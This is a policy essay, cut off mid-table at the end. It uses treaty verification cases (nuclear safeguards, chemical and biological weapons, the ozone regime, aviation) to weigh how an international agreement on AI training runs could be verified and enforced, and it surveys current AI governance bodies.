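Suppose a treaty limits the size of AI training runs, and a government expects a secret run above the limit to be worth $10 billion. It thinks there is a 20% chance that inspectors will discover the run and other countries will respond with trade restrictions costing it $30 billion. The expected penalty is $6 billion, which is less than the $10 billion gain, so the government expects to profit from cheating. The table shows what happens when the terms change.

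| Situation | Gain | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original terms | $10 billion | 20% | $30 billion | $6 billion | Yes |
| Better verification | $10 billion | 40% | $30 billion | $12 billion | No |
| Larger penalty | $10 billion | 20% | $60 billion | $12 billion | No |
| Excellent verification, no penalty | $10 billion | 90% | $0 | $0 | Yes |
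| Better verification, deeper treaty | $20 billion | 40% | $30 billion | $12 billion | Yes |

Doubling either the chance of detection or the penalty would deter the government in this example. A deeper treaty makes cheating more tempting. With a gain of $20 billion and a penalty of $30 billion, inspectors would need to catch more than two-thirds of violations. If the gain were above $30 billion, even certain detection would not deter the government.

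The fourth row is too pessimistic if a country that is caught also loses the gain. Chayes and Chayes make this point in a passage that Downs and colleagues quote. If other countries could stop the training run or catch up before it finished, a 90% chance of discovery would reduce the expected gain to $1 billion, which might not cover the cost of a hidden data centre. But inspectors would have to find the run early, because nobody can take back what a government has learned from a finished model.

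A penalty also has to be believable, and governments may hesitate to impose trade restrictions that hurt their own countries too. The strategist Fred Iklé raised the problem of enforcement in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?" Between the world wars, American officials knew about or suspected some of Japan's naval treaty violations, but domestic politics discouraged them from responding.

Often the only penalty for breaking a treaty is that the other side stops complying too. Downs and colleagues model two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5%, threatening to suspend the deal for two rounds is enough to prevent cheating. Larger cuts require longer suspensions, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal. Beyond a cut of about 37%, even threatening to abandon the deal forever doesn't prevent cheating. The exact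 numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the model shows why states without better penalties may settle for treaties that require only small changes.

Rules on oil tankers show how verification and penalties work together. From 1954 until 1978, an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, where violations were hard to detect. Discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit, or more. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast-water tanks, which inspectors could check in port. Ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and each day of detention cost its operator about $20,000. Compliance became almost perfect, although the new tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo.

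The international maritime body that ran the regime did not need a police force, because national ports enforced the rules. Rules about AI chips or data centres might be easier to check than rules about how people use a model, for much the same reason that a ship's tanks are easier to check than its discharges.

### What studies of treaties have found

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a synthesis of research on treaty effects in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work?*, that the team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. Only 82 reported their results in enough detail for a meta-analysis, which combines many studies statistically. The final analysis covered 53 treaties.

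The original studies measured outcomes ranging from trade to child labour, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its margin of uncertainty. This put all the results on one scale, but a high score can mean either that a treaty had a large effect or that a study measured a small effect very precisely.

Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but researchers found no significant overall benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results and was associated with more child labour. However, almost every country has ratified that convention, which leaves few others for comparison.

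Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only treaty design choice that seemed to help. Enforcement here means a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion, from a court, committee or other legal authority. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. This fits the arithmetic above, since detection alone may not deter anyone. But penalties can still depend on transparency, as they did with the tankers.

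Trade and finance treaties worked with or without formal enforcement. One likely reason is that a country can retaliate on its own by raising tariffs. Between 1974 and 1994, the United States threatened or imposed retaliation in half the disputes it took to GATT, according to Downs and colleagues.

The researchers' published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that they planned to examine enforcement before seeing the results. This makes it less likely that they picked out a chance finding. The finding still does not prove that adding penalties to a treaty would make it work, because states may accept penalties only when they already intend to comply, a selection problem that Downs and colleagues described.

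*Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* (Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks, 2016) had earlier shown how serious this problem can be. It added membership of GATT or the WTO, as a placebo, to 94 statistical analyses of outcomes that had little to do with trade, such as torture and literacy. Membership had a statistically significant "effect" about 34% of the time, when chance alone should have produced about 10%. Membership of a treaty on trade in endangered species had an "effect" about as often, and in one analysis it appeared to cut the likelihood of political instability by 43%.

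This casts doubt on some of the successes in the 2022 synthesis, which credits GATT with one of the largest reductions in child labour. Chaudoin and colleagues expect that the bias usually makes treaties look more effective than they are, because countries that would have behaved well anyway are more likely to join. If so, the poor results for environmental and security treaties are harder to dismiss.

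Newer work also makes the exception for trade look less certain. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* (Campos, Larch and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,547 estimates of the WTO's effect on trade from 71 papers. The estimates varied widely in size, and not all were positive. Researchers probably have better data on trade than on any other area, so confident claims about the average security treaty deserve even more suspicion.

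The synthesis also found that treaties negotiated by fewer countries tended to have larger effects. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that large groups weaken a text until everyone can accept it. Downs and colleagues had already proposed that a small club could set and enforce deeper commitments by leaving out states that would often need to break the rules. A few countries, above all the United States and China, host most frontier AI development, so an agreement among them could cover much of it. But the synthesis left out treaties between only two countries, and it offers little evidence about rivals who fear each other. Countries outside such a club would also be affected by its decisions about AI without having agreed to them.

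## What treaties achieved on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, ozone and aviation

Averages over dozens of treaties hide large differences in how well they worked. Governments have almost stopped producing the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after joining a treaty that banned such weapons. Individual cases give a better idea of what an agreement on AI would need.

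### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for controlling nuclear energy to the United Nations. Under it, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

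The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they are not diverting material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections, called safeguards. The five that had tested a bomb before 1967 promise to pursue disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

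President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, partly because inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gave countries some assurance that their neighbours were not building a bomb. American protection also gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less need for their own weapons, and American pressure helped to end secret programmes in South Korea and Taiwan.

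### How inspectors count uranium and plutonium

Each country tells the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors take measurements, and cameras and seals cover the time between visits. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals. At a plant that processes material, inspectors calculate

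material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 380 kg, it should have 120 kg left. If inspectors find 118 kg, either 2 kg is missing or the measurements are off. Measurement errors matter more at large plants. One that handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1% could show a discrepancy of 80 kg without any theft.

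The IAEA judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. That is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, so the 80 kg error would equal ten significant quantities of plutonium. The agency estimates that a well-prepared country could turn highly enriched uranium compounds into the metal parts of a bomb in one to three weeks. It aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of such uranium within one month (IAEA, 2025). A country could therefore finish the parts before inspectors noticed, though it would still have to assemble the weapon.

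Some experts think the IAEA's "significant quantities" are too large. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its members already underfund it. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues for cutting the quantities for weapons-usable material to about an eighth of their current size. The official threshold thus depends partly on how much inspection governments will pay for.

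### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited the material it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered a secret enrichment programme that had employed thousands of people. Some of the work had taken place at a research centre the inspectors had already been visiting, in buildings they had no right to enter.

The IAEA had checked that Iraq's declarations were correct but not that they were complete. It responded to this gap with the Additional Protocol of 1997. Countries that join report much more of their nuclear activity and let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but joining is voluntary.

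The IAEA did better in March 2003, when it told the Security Council that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and American search teams later reached the same conclusion as the inspectors.

Inspectors detected cheating by North Korea early. Their samples showed in 1992 that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused to let them see two suspected waste sites, but a 1994 deal froze its plutonium production for some years. After the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, which requires only three months' notice, and tested a bomb in 2006. Years of UN sanctions have not made it disarm.

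### Iran

In 2006 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for not cooperating with an inquiry into undeclared nuclear work, and the council later imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted extra inspections and tight limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. Inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021.

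On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the attacks began. This contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, has warned that it could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026).

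Inspectors had verified 98% of this uranium before the war, but the IAEA can no longer give any information about where it is. It also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared the day before the first attack, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In November 2026 Grossi told the board that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

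The IAEA can do little about this. Its board voted 23–3 in September to report Iran to the Security Council again, but Russia and China voted against, and either can veto action there (Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)). A dispute over Iran was the main reason the 2026 NPT review conference ended without agreement, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reports that some Iranian lawmakers want to leave the treaty.

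Iran's government says that inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens further attacks, and it worries that others will misuse information about its programme (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Iran has obvious reasons to avoid inspection, but the same worry about information would arise under an AI treaty, because an attacker could use a register of data centres to choose targets.

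### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Members must declare their stockpiles and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site, though no member has ever done so.

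Eight countries declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The last weapon in these stockpiles was American, and the OPCW (2023) confirmed its destruction on 7 July 2023, eleven years after the convention's final deadline. This was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of a whole category of declared weapons of mass destruction. Disarmament was easier because most armies had come to see little military value in chemical weapons.

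Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It did so under pressure from Russia and the United States, to avoid American airstrikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The OPCW (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared, and that other countries destroyed the chemicals it handed over.

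But Syria had not declared everything. An international inquiry blamed its government for another sarin attack in 2017, and Russia vetoed an extension of the inquiry that autumn. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Inspectors could search properly only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 they reported finding dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets (Associated Press, 2026). The United Nations reports that Syria had declared 26 sites and that the OPCW has information about more than 100 others. The new government's ambassador doubts that it can ever produce a completely accurate declaration (Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

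Small quantities are even harder to find. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile of nearly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Six months later, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy in England, with Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed in secret. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison but did not say who had made it. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement, and more than 20 countries expelled Russian officials. The convention's members added Novichoks to its lists of controlled chemicals in 2019.

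### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The only formal complaint came in 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of breaches. The council rejected Russia's request for an inquiry.

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, then violated it with a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, many of them for an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from a scientist who defected in 1989, and President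 Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Former Soviet scientists say they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, but it could not prove this because the treaty did not provide for inspections.

Governments spent several years negotiating a system of inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. The second objection is hard to dismiss, because the same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a country can destroy a small culture before inspectors arrive and grow another one later.

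### The ozone layer

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The protocol's requirements were fairly modest at first, but its members kept tightening them. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

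Members could revise the Montreal Protocol quickly because panels of scientists and engineers regularly told them how the ozone layer was changing and which substitutes were ready. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on a chemical that the protocol already covers, and the change binds every member without new ratification. The majority must include most of the developing countries that vote and most of the other countries that vote, though in practice governments have always reached consensus.

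The protocol also gave countries reasons to join. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, and a fund started in 1991 has provided more than $4 billion to help developing countries convert their factories. The largest manufacturer, DuPont, stood to profit from selling substitutes. Every country eventually joined, and production of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99%. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 state around 2066.

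In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that someone was breaking the ban on CFC-11, which is used to make insulating foam. Air measurements showed that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012. Scientists used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase, and possibly more, to eastern China. The Chinese government then cracked down on illegal production, and global emissions in 2019 were about 18,000 tonnes lower than in 2018.

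China had strong reasons to act, because its violation was public and it wanted to stay in good standing under a protocol that also paid for part of its switch away from CFCs. But the cheating had gone on for about five years before anybody reported it, even though CFC-11 emissions leave traces in the air worldwide.

### Aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN body with 193 members, sets standards for aviation, from pilots' licences to runway lights. A government that cannot follow a standard is supposed to tell the other members. Since 1999 ICAO has audited how well each country supervises its airlines, and it publishes the results.

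ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but its member countries can bar it from their airports. In 2015 an ICAO audit found serious gaps in Thailand's supervision of its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States did the same later that year. Thailand set up a new regulator and rechecked its airlines, and ICAO lifted its warning about the gaps in 2017.

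Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in a 2024 study that an airline passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, navigation and training explain much of the improvement, and nobody has isolated ICAO's share. ICAO has much less influence when a government deliberately breaks the rules. In 2021 Belarus used a false bomb threat to force down an airliner carrying an opposition journalist. The European Union closed its airports to Belarusian airlines within weeks, but ICAO took over a year to condemn the incident.

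### What made the difference

| | Who has to change | How visible the activity is | Substitutes | Shared interest | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | States, few of which can enrich uranium | High at declared sites, low at secret ones | Nuclear power without bombs, protection by an ally | Strong for most states, though nine keep their weapons | UN sanctions, which five states can veto |
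| Chemical weapons | Eight states with declared stockpiles, plus the chemical industry | High for large stockpiles, low for small batches | Other weapons | Strong, because the weapons had limited military value | Loss of voting rights, sanctions by other states |
| Biological weapons | Any state with suitable laboratories | Very low | Other weapons | Strong in principle, weakened by mistrust | Complaint to the Security Council |
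| Ozone | A limited number of chemical producers and their customers | High in total, because the gases collect in the air | Good and increasingly cheap | Very strong | Loss of trade and funding |
| Aviation | States and their airlines | High, because aircraft land at foreign airports | Not needed | Very strong | Loss of routes |
| Frontier AI | A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China | High for large data centres, low for models and their uses | None as capable | Mixed, because rivals fear accidents but want to lead | None yet, though states could withhold chips |

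The ozone and aviation treaties had the best results and the easiest conditions. Nearly everyone wanted the goal, and members could exclude a violator from something valuable without Security Council approval. Inspectors have done some of their best work on nuclear weapons, where penalties are less reliable. This fits the earlier calculation about cheating, in which even excellent detection deters nobody unless a penalty follows.

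These cases can't establish which condition mattered most. There are only five, and the favourable conditions tend to occur together.

### Counting chips

Training a frontier model requires thousands of specialised chips, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced ones. Large data centres also use as much electricity as a town. An inspector who knows how many chips a developer has can estimate how long a training run would take:

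time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second).

The table uses the American threshold of 10^26 operations. It assumes chips like Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, each running at a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second and drawing about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 8 years | 1.5 megawatts |
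| 10,000 | About 9.5 months | 15 megawatts |
| 100,000 | About 29 days | 150 megawatts |

A secret run therefore has to be either slow or easy to spot. Monthly inspections would give several chances to catch the run on 10,000 chips. They could miss the run on 100,000 chips, but a site that large would be hard to hide from satellites. Newer chips are several times faster, which makes hiding easier, and a developer might also split the work between several smaller sites.

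*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how outsiders could locate AI chips, check that known chips are not being used in a large training run, and confirm that the results of a model's safety tests are genuine. Random sampling suits the second task. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden run. If inspectors can tell what a chip has been used for, examining 300 at random gives them about a 95% chance of finding at least one of these, because 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

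Finding out what a chip has been used for is harder. The developer could keep records of its training and let inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of the calculation. But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors have to distinguish rounding errors from false records. The developer will also want to keep its methods secret.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks, so that if a violator evades one, another may still detect the violation. The layers include security features built into the chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection would have helped with the Soviet biological weapons programme, which outsiders understood only after people who had worked in it defected. Much of the monitoring technology still needs development and testing.

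Sampling works only on chips that inspectors know about, so an AI treaty would have the same weakness that Iraq exposed in the NPT. There are few enough chip factories that inspectors could follow new chips from production to data centre, but tracing the millions that companies have already sold would be much harder.

### The nuclear analogy

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons often have this kind of inspection in mind. Both technologies depend on scarce equipment that few countries can make, and rival governments may fear the same disaster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites the history of arms control as evidence that extreme shared risks can lead even rivals to cooperate. In 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By 1991, they had destroyed 2,692 of them under mutual inspection.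 Verification made the deal possible, but the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

The comparison with nuclear material works less well once a developer has finished training a model. Anyone who obtains the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can copy them indefinitely, which is impossible with plutonium. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so inspectors who could count every large data centre would still struggle to find out who was using a stolen model, or for what. In this respect AI is more like biological weapons, because a small sample of a pathogen is enough to grow a new stock.

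Compute thresholds for AI would also go out of date faster than nuclear thresholds. The IAEA still uses the significant quantities for uranium that it published in 1980, because the physics of a bomb does not change. The compute needed to match a given AI model, however, has been halving about every eight months. If that continued for five years, a developer could match today's model with about 1/180 of the compute, and 10,000 chips could do what takes 1.8 million today.

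The nuclear bargain also depends on separating peaceful uses from military ones. The Bushehr reactor runs on uranium enriched to 4.5%, while weapons typically need about 90%, so a country can have nuclear power without coming close to a bomb. Broad-scope AI has no such gap, since a model that is good at finding software flaws can help to repair or exploit them. A treaty that limited the most capable models would deprive its members of medicines, software and profits as well as weapons. Governments would be much more tempted to cheat, and companies would lobby them not to join.

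*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses compute thresholds as a stand-in for proof that a system is safe, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to base a treaty on such proof. It also mentions an alternative to cooperation, in which the United States keeps its lead through strict export controls on chips and very strong security for model weights. That might slow other countries, but it would not restrain American developers.

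An AI treaty could borrow from several existing agreements instead of copying the whole NPT. Inspectors could count chips as the IAEA counts uranium, and members could revise the compute threshold by majority vote, as Montreal Protocol members can revise limits on chemicals. Countries that make chips or chipmaking machines could refuse to supply a violator, much as governments close their airports to unsafe airlines. That penalty would not need the Security Council's approval, but it would have little effect on a country that could make enough advanced chips of its own, as China is trying to do.

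## International bodies for AI so far

Since 2023, governments have set up bodies that study AI, host discussions about it, or collect information that companies volunteer. They have not negotiated a treaty to count chips or limit training runs.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to summarise research for governments. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed 40 experts to the panel by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. They include two scientists from the United States and two from China. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel may describe evidence but not recommend policies, and its mandate excludes military AI.

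The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared in July, less than four months after the panel first met. It warns that by the time governments have clear evidence, it may be too late to act, which is half of Collingridge's dilemma. It says the evidence is poor because developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from statutes to company codes, but found little evidence about how well any of them work.

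The panel cannot solve the problem of access because it reviews existing research and has no right to examine a model. It also relies on donors, which so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and a fund of the philanthropic Omidyar Network. Jason Tucker and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the first report did not establish the panel's independence. Still, experts from countries including the United States, China, Russia and Iran broadly agreed on a text that covers loss of control over AI as well as jobs and languages. The United Nations (2026) expects a fuller report in 2027.

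### Two days in Geneva

The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common ways to check their risks, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*.

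The meeting produced no commitments. The co-chairs found emerging agreement on four points that hardly any government would dispute, listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*: AI brings both promise and risk, countries have very unequal resources, human rights and children need protection, and nobody can govern AI alone.

The consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Governments were the only group to prioritise capacity-building, meaning help for countries to develop, use and regulate AI. Most other groups put safety first. A government with no large data centres may reasonably worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it.

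The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, so the dialogue could end before the panel members finish their terms.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. Countries that join must make sure their authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks and give people ways to challenge decisions.

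The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, in September 2024 (Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI*). Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*), and the Council of Europe announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026.

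The convention takes effect about three months after five parties, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The EU counts towards the five but not the three. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the convention had not taken effect by mid-June, when Albania signed, and Canada, Israel and Japan had not ratified it.

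The convention's exemptions cover much of what worries people about frontier models. It does not apply to national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It excludes most research and development before a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. Each country can either apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or take other suitable measures. Countries report to one another on what they have done, but no court enforces the convention. For the EU, it is also shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because the AI Act already demands more.

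### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in declaring that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish, by the following summit, what level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they planned to stay below it. Several missed the deadline. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration.

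The United States signed again in New Delhi in February 2026, along with China and 84 other countries. But the text contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). Roughly three times as many countries signed as at Bletchley, and the subject had moved away from catastrophic risk. Poirier and Hoffman would expect a weaker text from so large a group.

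The summits' most useful product may be the series of scientific reports that the Bletchley countries commissioned. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich democracies) nominated advisers. Unnamed policy specialists at a July discussion, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, observed that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk also appear in Chinese AI law. California's rules on reporting incidents draw on the report too. These effects are small, but they have reached domestic law in both leading AI countries.

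### Testing institutes and company reports

National AI institutes formed a network in 2024, with ten founding members that included the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU but not China. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members have tested models together to see how results vary between languages and when models act as agents. Shared methods matter because two institutes that word their questions differently can get different results from the same model. The network cannot require anyone to provide a model, so it depends on the access that each institute has negotiated or that its national law provides.

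Companies also report on themselves through the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of rich democracies began in 2023. The OECD publishes their answers to questions about how they find and manage risks, and about 20 organisations took part in the first round in 2025. Outsiders can compare the answers, but nobody inspects the companies to check the answers are true. The organisers updated the questions in May 2026, but G7 leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted at their June summit, Tanner and colleagues note.

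### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The signers of the resulting Paris Call agreed to develop a common framework for testing frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and warn one another about serious incidents. Developers promised to build ways to shut down their models, including during training, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

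The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. Of the five developers facing the California lawsuit, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed.

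CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. It sets no deadlines and no common limit on acceptable risk. Developers agreed to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives them ample grounds to refuse. The Dutch version lists verification as an urgent priority, but the Canadian version omits the word.

### Guterres's deadline

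Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres urged countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with credible, independent oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Participants proposed that poorer countries share regional pools of AI chips.

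A year is very little time, given that the Council of Europe took about two years to negotiate its convention, mostly among friendly governments. Guterres's term also ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to persuade countries to meet the deadline.

### What Washington and Beijing want

The White House complained in its July 2025 AI Action Plan that international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation and let Chinese companies influence standards. That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. The administration does cooperate on voluntary texts that suit its aims, and in June 2026 it signed a statement on AI and economic growth with 34 other countries. At the Geneva dialogue, its representative spoke mainly about adoption and growth.

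China published its own Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025 and supported the UN as the main forum. It also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, to help countries develop AI. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026 at a conference where President Xi Jinping gave the keynote address (Jiemian, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*). No Western countries and few African ones joined. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe thought the project was mostly for show and that China had helped other countries more by releasing downloadable models.

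A realist like Mearsheimer would expect this division. The United States has the most to lose from common limits because it is in the lead, while its rival can support a UN process knowing that the US will probably block strict rules.

Officials from the two governments also met directly, in Geneva in May 2024, to discuss AI risks. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make, since neither side was known to want AI to control those decisions, and neither can check that the other is keeping it. Participants in the July discussion suggested other narrow subjects, such as responding to incidents involving downloadable models.

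### Whether science and standards can come first

| Body or instrument | Mandate | Membership | Expertise | Access to models | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Review research, except on military AI | 40 experts | High | None of its own | None |
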